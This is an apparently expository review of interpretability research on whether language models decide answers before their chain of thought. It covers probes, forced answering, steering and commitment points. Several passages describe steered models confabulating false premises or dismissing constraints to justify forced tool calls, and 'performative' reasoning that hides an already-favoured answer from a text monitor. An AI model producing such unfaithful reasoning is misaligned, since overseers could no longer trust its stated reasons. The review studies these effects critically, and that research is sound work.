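In this simplified case, a perfect probe would get an AUROC of 0.9 if every question still had a 10% chance of going the other way. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to roughly the 70% leaning in Ruth's example, which left much to be settled in her two pages. Only the values around 0.99 imply that the outcome was practically certain at the colon.

Even those answers could change. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and had GPT-5 edit the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The models switched to the wrong answer in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, and in 10% to 38% on social judgements. The researchers describe such answers as formed beforehand but held "defeasibly", meaning that they are open to revision. However, a sensible reasoner who knew the right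 answer would not abandon it so readily because a few words had been altered.

In another test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer at once. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. They take this as direct support for the view that the answer was there before the reasoning. In two cases, though, the results don't match the probe's. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the probe had an AUROC of 0.956, yet replacing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. Some of that probably comes from the odd format, since in a cleaner test without reasoning the model's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 77.8%. On logical deduction, the probes for the three smallest models had AUROCs of only about 0.7, but 2% of the answers or fewer changed, so those models didn't need the reasoning for those questions. Either the probe missed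 an answer that was present, or the model worked it out in the few forward passes after the dots, so a weak probe is poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

### Tool calls in reasoning models

The five models had no training in long deliberation, so the study leaves open whether reasoning models also have their answers early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They looked at whether the model would call a tool, which means sending a request to an outside program such as a weather service, instead of replying in words.

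The queries came from two benchmarks. When2Call presents a request with a list of available tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the tools can't help. The researchers built the second benchmark by combining two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where the tools don't match the request and one with simple tasks that the tools can solve. They trained a separate probe for each of nine positions in the text at each sampled layer. Each probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, and was trained to predict what the model actually did.

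Just before the first token of reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell to a low point about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The first and last readings agreed on the decision more than 80% of the time, and the last almost always matched what the model did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model, showed the same early signal and dip, but its early readings agreed less often with the final one.

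Out of 100 queries, up to 20 ended in a different action from the one the first probe indicated. Some of those are probe errors and others may be decisions the model changed while reasoning, but the agreement rate can't separate them. Two readings of a yes/no decision would also agree about half the time by chance if both actions were equally common, so 80% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The dip early in the reasoning is some evidence against the idea that the activations hold a finished decision while the model writes, because the probe should have been able to read such a decision throughout. However, the model is often restating the request at that stage, and its activations may mostly concern the words it is writing, which could also explain the dip.

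### What else a probe might be reading

In both studies, a probe may succeed only because the wording of the prompt reveals the answer. Some When2Call prompts come with an empty list of tools, so the prompt alone is enough to predict that the model won't call one. In the combined BFCL set, a probe could do well by recognising which of the two parts a query came from. In the anachronism task, word counts are enough to spot "iPhone" in a sentence about the Second World War. They help much less with a problem about three books on a shelf, where the answer depends on the order. So a probe that used only the wording might also do very well on anachronisms and badly on logic.

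To test this, a researcher can train a second classifier on the prompt text alone and see whether it does as well as the probe. Neither study reports such a comparison. Surface features of a prompt can be informative. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, and a classifier given only the prompt's length reached 0.657.

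*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) ran the comparison on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The model read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak up, for example to correct a wrong fact, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A text-only classifier, which weighted words by how distinctive they were, reached 0.631, a difference well within the margins of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. The researchers also trained the same model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone, which shows that such probes can detect an early decision in this task.

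In this task, Qwen3-8B seems to have decided very little before it began to reason. Mendi and Bent addressed two issues that the two larger claims leave open. They compared conversations of the same type, since a probe can otherwise succeed by telling apart two sources of data, as it could in the combined BFCL set. They also chose the layer without looking at the test examples. However, their sample was small, with 196 examples in the analysis that tracked the decision through the reasoning. Their main result comes from conversations shortened to three lines, and in full conversations they found a modest early signal beyond the text. The high score after the reasoning is less informative, because by then the probe may be detecting what the model has just written.

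Even if a probe beat a text-only classifier, that would not show that the model had decided on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer can be decodable even if the model would not give it when made to respond immediately, and even if later computation would overturn it. In the paper's arithmetic tasks, probes recovered information about carried digits throughout the reasoning, but the model's favoured answer usually became stably correct only near the end.

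To see what their probes had picked up, Cox and colleagues translated each probe direction into the words it would make the model more likely to produce. Many of the words were meaningless fragments, but for anachronisms they included "impossible", and for unacceptable actions "inappropriate" and "prohibited". The researchers conclude that the probes detect general concepts, such as impossibility, whose presence lets an observer infer the answer. They think it reasonable to call such a concept a "pre-committed answer". That may be right for these tasks, where recognising that the iPhone is impossible leaves hardly anything else to work out. On a harder question, a model might register early that one option looks odd and still have most of the reasoning to do.

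A small experiment illustrates how a model's early leaning can differ from its final answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then gave activations from just before the recommendation to an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and asked which recommendation was coming. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and for five of the six that ended in "drive". It usually answered "drive" on unrelated text, so a general preference for "walk" doesn't explain this. If the readings are right, five of the six runs reached the correct answer despite an internal leaning the other way, and it would have been wrong to infer from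 those readings that the model had already decided.

The evidence is thin, since it rests on six runs and an oracle whose accuracy depends on how the question is worded. When Jo asked the oracle the open question "What answer is this model going to give?", it identified the answer in only two of 16 runs, even when its input included the words of the answer. When the question named the two options, it identified the answer in 11. Nine of the ten correct answers came when the model reasoned first, which fits the idea that reasoning sometimes overrides the model's initial leaning. But the model still recommended walking in at least 85% of runs under every version of the prompt, so reasoning corrected few answers.

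### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe that merely read the wording would have no reason to affect the answer. Both studies therefore used their early readings to steer.

On questions that a model had answered correctly, Cox and colleagues added the probe direction $\mathbf{w}$, multiplied by a chosen strength, to push the model towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. The random pushes levelled off at changing about 50% of answers, the rate expected if a push reduces a model to guessing on yes/no questions. The probe direction changed more answers than the random ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and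 Garriga-Alonso, reports that answers flipped in over 50% of cases. The full paper says only "often", with a clear advantage over random pushes in most combinations. At high strengths the models frequently produced no readable answer, which ended most of the tests early.

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction in the same way, from the averages for "tool" and "no tool" decisions. They tried it on 100 unseen queries for each model, benchmark and direction. At the greatest strength, these shares of the decisions flipped:

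| Model and benchmark | Pushed out of calling a tool | Pushed into calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they used a direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task. It flipped nothing for either model on either benchmark. This contrast is cleaner than the one in the first study, although it comes from a single control direction rather than many random ones.

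The early activations contain a direction that, when added to the model's activations, can change what the model does. This doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer before it began to reason, because neither study added the direction only at that point. Cox and colleagues added it at every token the model wrote, including those of the final answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its writing. In both studies, the change could therefore have come from adding the direction during the reasoning or the final answer.

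Cox and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from a direct push on the final words, and they take no position on whether they changed an existing commitment. A better test would push only at the last token before the reasoning. If the answer still flipped, the change to the model's state at that token would have caused it. Stopping the push before the final answer, which Cox and colleagues suggest for future work, would at least rule out a direct effect on the answer's wording.

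Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the same push flipped fewer decisions when Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, it flipped 18% in one direction and 29% in the other, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning on. The larger effect with reasoning on suggests that some of it passed through the text. If the push had simply replaced one ready-made decision with another, and the reasoning had only justified it, switching off the reasoning should have made little difference. But the effect may also be larger because a model that writes more tokens gets pushed more times.

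The other clue is how long the model reasoned without steering. In all eight comparisons, its unsteered reasoning was longer on average for the queries whose decisions steering later flipped than for those whose decisions held. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, it averaged 420 tokens on queries where steering produced a tool call and 158 on those where steering failed. In one comparison the difference was negligible, at about 716 tokens against 709. Longer reasoning is a rough sign of a harder or closer question. If that is true here, steering worked best on the decisions that were furthest from being fixed.

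Some of those decisions were very firm. In one case, Qwen3-4B was asked for an application's name and version but had no tool that could supply them. The probe estimated the probability that it would call a tool at less than one in a hundred million. When steered, the model began by writing that it needed the weather function, then went through the tools it actually had, found none suitable and declined as before.

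### The reasons models gave for steered answers

Cox and colleagues sorted the texts that models wrote when steering changed their answers by whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They call it *confabulation* when a model states a false premise that supports the steered answer. In their example, a model had to judge a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, it stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered "yes". They call it *non-entailment* when the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. For example, one model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

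Texts that fail on both counts, with false premises and an answer that doesn't follow even from those, count as *hallucination*. These incoherent texts became more common as the push got stronger. GPT-5-mini did the sorting, and to check its consistency, the researchers drew 200 classified texts at random and had it sort them again. The two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the labels. In the first round, the 200 included 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and five texts wrongly classed as sound. The two revealing patterns, confabulation and non-entailment, therefore made up less than half of the sample.

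Confabulation and non-entailment also imply different routes to the answer. In the lime case, the answer went against the written reasoning, so the push must have affected the answer some other way, quite possibly by acting on its tokens directly. In the Messi case, the answer follows from the written reasoning. The push may have produced the false premise, and the premise may then have produced the answer, in which case the reasoning did help determine the answer. Cox and colleagues think the choice of premise suggests that the answer came first, since the model has to find a falsehood that fits the conclusion. That is a reasonable inference, but a push towards "plausible" might also distort what the model represents about Messi, and then the text would show how the model actually derived its answer from that distorted belief.

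Esakkiraja and colleagues found that reasoning models, too, can invent support for a decision they are steered towards. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. The probe's estimated probability of a tool call was 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play a song and gave that answer. When steered towards a call, it again noted that the tool was for volume and the request was for music. It then speculated that the tool might be what the user wanted, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made the call.

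Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and put it into one of six categories. One of the six, "no meaningful difference", contained none of the flipped decisions. Adding up the flipped decisions that both judges classified alike, over both models and both benchmarks, gives:

| Category of response | Pushed into a tool call | Pushed out of a tool call |
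|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support: invents facts, values or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Constraint override: admits an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Seamless divergence: argues fluently for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| Inflated deliberation: hedges and re-evaluates far more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability: argues one way, then shifts | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The researchers summarise this as rationalization, and the label fits nearly every case where steering pushes a model into a tool call. This is partly due to the task, however, because a model forced to make a call will often have to make up a necessary detail that the request lacks. When steering pushed the models away from a call, their reasoning mostly became hesitant. Qwen3-4B had at first called the search tool without trouble when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, its reasoning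 raised the question of whether the tool also needed the state, and it wrote nearly three times as much before asking the user for more information. That reads more like worry over a detail than defence of a conclusion. In a similar case, about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model wrote more than three and a half times as much and then made the same call as before.

The judges agreed on 62 to 93 of the 100 responses in each setting. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 1 in 36, but two judges picking at random from six categories would agree 1 time in 6. The 1 in 36 figure is the chance that both pick one particular category. The observed agreement is still far above 1 in 6, so the categories probably capture something real. The results show that a model can write supporting reasons for an action that experimenters forced on it. They don't show how often models do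 this without steering.

### A reasoning model that steering barely moved

Cox and colleagues got very different results when they repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than for the other models. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on what it writes, so that most of the reasoning happens in the chain of thought.

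This is the most important limit on the first study, whose evidence that early activations control the answer comes entirely from models not trained to deliberate. But the failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B may be due more to the method than to the model. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought that design called for a different technique. A direction that predicts well may also be the wrong one to steer along. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, two kinds of direction with markedly different geometry identified the type of error about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%. Steering also flipped up to 79% of decisions in the tool-calling experiments, which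 makes it hard to believe that reasoning models in general resist this kind of steering.

Later work also found early signals of whether a reasoning model will comply with a request or refuse it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The paper's text control used only the first word the model wrote, which predicted little, so it can't rule out that the wording of the request was enough to predict the outcome.

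In their other test, which doesn't depend on probes, they ran each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless, 70% to 97% of requests had the same outcome both ways. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three of the models became more likely to comply with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. These shifts suggest that reasoning changed the models' general caution rather than giving them reasons specific to each request.

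It may often be obvious at a glance whether to refuse a request, just as it is easy to spot an anachronism. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used puzzles with several valid solutions, so you can't tell from the prompt which one the model will give. GPT-OSS-20B typically became 90% committed to its eventual solution only about 80% of the way through its reasoning.

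## At what point in the reasoning does the answer stop changing?

A probe at the end of the prompt gives a single reading, before the model has written anything. To find out when the answer stops changing, researchers take readings throughout the reasoning. In some tasks the answer hardly ever changes, and in others it keeps changing until late in the reasoning.

### Interrupting the model after every sentence

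Most of these studies use forced answering, a procedure that goes back to Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The researchers first have the model produce a complete chain of thought and a final answer. Then they give it the question with none of the reasoning, followed by the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the first few characters of an answer, so that the model can only fill in the rest. They repeat this with the first sentence of the reasoning included, then the first two, and so on to the end. Datta, Zhao and colleagues call the resulting series of answers an answer trajectory in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026).

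Suppose a model writes seven sentences about a four-option question and then answers D. In the table, step 0 is the forced answer with no reasoning, and confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer in that row.

| Step | Forced answer | Confidence | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.30 | |
| 1 | B | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 2 | C | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 3 | C | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 4 | D | 0.93 | 0.52 |
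| 5 | D | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 6 | D | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 7 | D | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The answer switches three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. B lasts for only one step, so Datta and colleagues would also count it as a brief flip, meaning a departure of at most three steps from an answer that then returns. The last switch is the one into step 4. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after step $i$, the last switch leads into step

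$$s = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i-1} \,\}$$

Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens the model has written by the end of step $i$, and let $n$ be the last step. The model writes $T_n - T_s$ tokens after that switch, which in the example are the tokens in steps 5 to 7.

Brief flips are common in real traces. Qwen3-4B averaged about two per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on mathematics problems. A flip near the end would make the answer look undecided until then, so Datta and colleagues also calculate smoothed trajectories, which count a new answer only when it has appeared several times in a row. Requiring three in a row removes B from the example, and D counts from step 6.

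Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the confidence as well as the answer. Their commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence after step $i$. In the example, the boundary is step 4, where the confidence rises by 0.52. The next largest rise is 0.06. To separate guesses from noise, Scalena and colleagues also set a threshold halfway between the first and the last confidence, which here is 0.625. They don't count a forced answer below the threshold as a guess, so B, at 0.32, doesn't count. If the model had given B a probability of 0.8 at that step, they would call it a mid-guess, which is an answer that the model gives a high probability for a while before switching to another.

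The last switch and the commitment boundary coincide in this example, but they can occur at different steps. Suppose the forced answer had been D at every step, with the same confidences. There would be no switches, so Datta and colleagues would record the answer as fixed from the start. But at step 0 the model would have given D a probability of only 0.30, close to the 0.25 each of the four options would get from an even spread, and the commitment boundary would still be at step 4. A trajectory without switches is therefore weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems.

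### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the latter at two reasoning-effort settings. The models answered four-option exam questions, solved mathematics problems with single-number answers, wrote queries for a search tool, and chose one tool from a list. On Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

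Those averages combine very different tasks. In the raw trajectories, the results by task were:

| Task | Answer never switched, Qwen3-4B | Answer never switched, range over all models and settings | Share of reasoning after the last switch, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 50–68% | 35.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 8–31% | 42.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 54–88% | 64.7% |
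| Tool selection | 97.7% | 87–99% | 41.3% |

When one tool on the list plainly provides what a user asks for, the model has little to work out, and it nearly always names the same tool with no reasoning as it does at the end. Mathematics problems come with no list of answers to choose from, and Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at least once in about four out of five traces, and seven times on average. Search queries are harder to interpret because the model composed a new query at each step. Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if a standard similarity measure put them close enough together, so some of the switches may only be changes of wording.

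The two headline figures fit the smoothed trajectories better than the raw ones. In the raw data, the answer changed in about 37% of queries, and an average of about 550 tokens followed the last switch across the four tasks. The token averages appear to leave out traces with no switch. In those traces, the forced answer was already final before the reasoning began, so the 760-token figure probably understates how much text Qwen3-4B wrote without changing its answer.

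In mathematics, the second half of the reasoning still matters for many answers, because cutting it off lowers accuracy. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to detect when Qwen3-4B's answer had stopped changing, and halted the model at that point. On the mathematics problems, a lenient setting saved about 500 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. They report a loss of roughly 4% from saving 1,000 tokens, but their detailed results for the same probe show a loss of 19 points from saving 1,048 tokens, about half of the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by 60 points.

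Answers do not always settle earlier on easier questions. In a further test on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, the model got only 5.2% right, yet its answer never switched in 39.2% of cases. Even if those cases included every correct answer, at least 34% of all the answers were wrong from the start and never changed. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model got 72.7% right, and its answer never switched in only 27.2% of cases. An answer can stay the same because the model already had the right answer or because it could not improve on a bad guess.

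### Recall questions and graduate science

Boppana and colleagues made the most direct comparison of easy and hard questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe, by forced answering, and with a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either named the option the reasoning was leading to or replied "N/A".

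On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor could do so only later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model already favours an answer strongly and keeps writing without revealing it. They measure this with a performativity rate. They divide the reasoning into twentieths, calculate how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rises in each, and average the difference between the two slopes:

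$$\text{rate} = \text{mean}\;\lvert \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \rvert$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over the whole trace, while the monitor's rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, so the rate is 0.70. If both rise together from 0.30 to 0.90, the rate is 0. They found these rates, using the probe or forced answering as the measure of what the model favours:

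| Model | Measure | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answering | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Forced answering | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for R1, where all three methods started near chance on the science questions and improved together, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer in its chain of thought. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rate on the harder questions was still about half the rate on the easier ones.

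The rate has two weaknesses. First, it compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a rate of 0, even though the text would leave out a good deal. Second, Boppana and colleagues told the monitor to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly showed a preference, and not to count a review of the options as one. This was sensible, since the monitor might otherwise have solved the question itself, but it means that any trace that begins by reviewing the options will look performative if the model already favours one, even if the review is a real check.

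Two of R1's traces on MMLU show the difference between a review that has an effect and one that doesn't. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Right after the prompt, the probe's confidence in option B was already above 90%. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change.

The other question asked what the line `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3, given a tuple whose first item is the string "abcd". Python 2 prints that string, but Python 3 gives an error because `print` needs brackets. The probe first predicted B, the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38 R1 compared the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the experimenters had stopped R1 when the probe first reached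 90%, they would have recorded the wrong answer as final.

Such reversals seem to be rare on MMLU. When Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95%, and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. However, overall accuracy doesn't reflect any cases where further reasoning would have replaced one wrong answer with another, or where corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

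How hard a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, which were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. For the smallest, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while for R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, it was accurate almost at once. R1 may be able to answer questions from memory that the smallest model has to work out. But size doesn't explain everything, because the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models gave largely similar results, and R1 differs from all of them in training as well as size.

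### What it means when a model writes "wait"

Reasoning models often write remarks like "wait" or "actually, that's wrong", which suggest that the question is still open. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned what it had written before. They report in their abstract that these steps, which they call inflection points, occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

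Their own figures support a weaker claim. In 215 of 522 traces by R1 on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, while the rest had 0.045, a little over twice as many. In GPT-OSS 120B the ratio was slightly under two. For backtracking alone the ratio was three, but the rates were only 0.003 and 0.001. The comparison group also isn't limited to traces with large shifts, since it includes any trace where the probe's confidence stayed at 85% throughout.

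They tested whether the remark or the change in the probe's reading comes first, and the results were mixed. For R1 on MMLU, the model was about twice as likely to question its earlier reasoning within ten steps of a large shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the remarks sometimes came before the shifts, and the result could change with the length of the window or the minimum size of shift counted. Writing the remark may help to change the answer if it comes first, but if the shift comes first, the remark reflects a change that has already happened. The data don't show which order is more common.

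Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that began with words like "wait", "but" or "check" and found them about as often after the commitment boundary as before it. This is compatible with the monitor's result, which compares different traces rather than parts of the same trace. The monitor was also instructed to mark only real changes of course, not every sentence that began with such a word. Together, the results suggest that frequent second thoughts are a mild sign that a question was open at some point in the trace, but a single "wait" reveals almost nothing about whether it is open at that point.

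### One sentence usually carries the jump

Scalena and colleagues applied forced answering to Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, on two sets of competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary 13% to 23% of the way through its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B often reached it 43% to 68% of the way through. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in all traces.

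They kept only traces where the reasoning made a difference, dropping those where the model could answer correctly without reasoning and those where the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. By the openness test, every question they kept was open at the start, so their results can't show how often reasoning matters. The selection also guaranteed a large rise in confidence in each trace, but that rise could have been spread over dozens of sentences instead of coming mostly from one.

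A sudden jump at the boundary sentence can still depend on the sentences before it. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper can't give the product until the last addition, and could offer only a poor guess if interrupted earlier. Her confidence would jump at the last line, but she needs the partial products above it to write that line.

Scalena and colleagues tested this by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from the 2025 AIME. They picked a percentage of the numbers at random and changed each by between 1 and 5, up or down. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. These shares of the answers stayed the same:

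| Numbers corrupted | Corruption before the boundary | Corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter to the answer, but the comparison between the columns is less fair than it looks because the two conditions leave different amounts of clean text. When the researchers corrupted the text after the boundary, the model could still read all the working before it, which is enough to produce the answer. When they corrupted the numbers before the boundary, the model had no clean text because they had also removed everything after it. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier numbers and keep the later text, since the model might recover the answer from a later sentence that repeats it.

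Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their results at 50% don't support this, since corrupting the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The later text rarely changes the answer when left uncorrupted, but the model evidently still uses it to produce the answer. The researchers do caution against treating this text as useless, and note that it might serve purposes their method can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

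The text before the boundary often contains more than one serious candidate answer. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B's traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The same mid-guesses tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again. For pairs of separate attempts, Scalena and colleagues divided the number of mid-guesses found in both by the number found in at least one, and the median was 0.71. Random noise from the interruption would be unlikely to produce so much overlap. The model seems to consider particular wrong answers before reaching its final one, though some mid-guesses may just be intermediate results that it hadn't finished working with.

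### A decision that appears only at the end

Mendi and Bent found a much later point in a task where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a conversation. They trained probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and at its end. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at the first three points, statistically no better than the text-only classifier's, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

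Early on, the activations did contain information about which of five kinds of help each conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Before the reasoning began, a probe could identify the right kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, where guessing gives 0.20. By the end, this had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first identifies the kind of situation and then uses the reasoning to work out how to respond, which is what deliberation on an open question should look like. But the kind of help is a property of the conversation, so the early signal may show only that the model had encoded what the conversation was about.

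The decision may have formed earlier than Mendi and Bent's results suggest. Their probes read the activations at a single token, and such probes work badly in the middle of a long text. On R1's MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes were right only 32% of the time and improved slightly only towards the end, while their pooled probes reached 88%. With only the single-token probes, one would have wrongly concluded that R1's answers on MMLU formed late. Mendi and Bent's probes may likewise have missed information about the decision that Qwen3-8B already held halfway through. A pooled probe on the same conversations would show whether they did.

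If the late decision is real, the task alone can't explain it, because the version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent trained to skip the reasoning showed its decision at the end of the prompt. So training a model to respond differently can change when it settles on an answer to the same question.

### Difficulty, type of task and model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that difficulty largely determines how early an answer forms, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the easy questions, on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers, so excluding them was bound to make difficulty matter less in the results.

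The effect of model family is hard to interpret when expressed as a percentage of the trace. Gemma 4 might reach the boundary after 20% of its reasoning because it settles quickly or because it writes a lot afterwards. Datta and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B show how much this can matter. On mathematics problems, the model wrote 307 tokens after the last switch at medium reasoning effort and 824 at high effort, so the share of the reasoning that came after the switch rose from 25% to 40%. The answer switched about 13 times per trace at both settings. Judged by the percentage, the model seems to decide earlier at high effort, but the main difference is that it writes for longer after its last switch.

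The type of task matters separately from its difficulty. A model can recognise the answer in a list of options or tools, but it has to calculate a number. The answer format also affects how often a switch can be observed. A model that leans weakly towards C will give the same letter at each step, while an unfinished calculation yields a different number at almost every interruption. Part of the difference between multiple choice and mathematics in Datta and colleagues' results may therefore come from the answer format rather than from how much the model had left to decide.

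### When a forced answer is only a guess

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that an interrupted model may commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning, and this seems to matter in practice. When forced to answer competition problems, Gemma 4 often gave intermediate numbers from its calculation rather than guesses at the final answer. For instance, it might say 21 when it was partway through computing 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

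Boppana and colleagues saw something similar in two of the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the second half of the reasoning, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer, but the probe's predictions didn't get worse. They suggest that the interrupted model relied too heavily on whatever it was working on and produced a plausible answer. If so, forced answering would make these models look less settled than they were.

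An interruption can also push the answer in a particular direction. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B decided to speak up in almost every one of Mendi and Bent's conversations. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all of the changes were towards speaking up. Some of the interrupted decisions therefore reflect the model's habit when its reasoning is missing or broken, and are weak evidence of which way it was leaning. Still, fewer decisions changed with half-finished reasoning than with filler, which suggests that the content of the reasoning had already influenced the decision.

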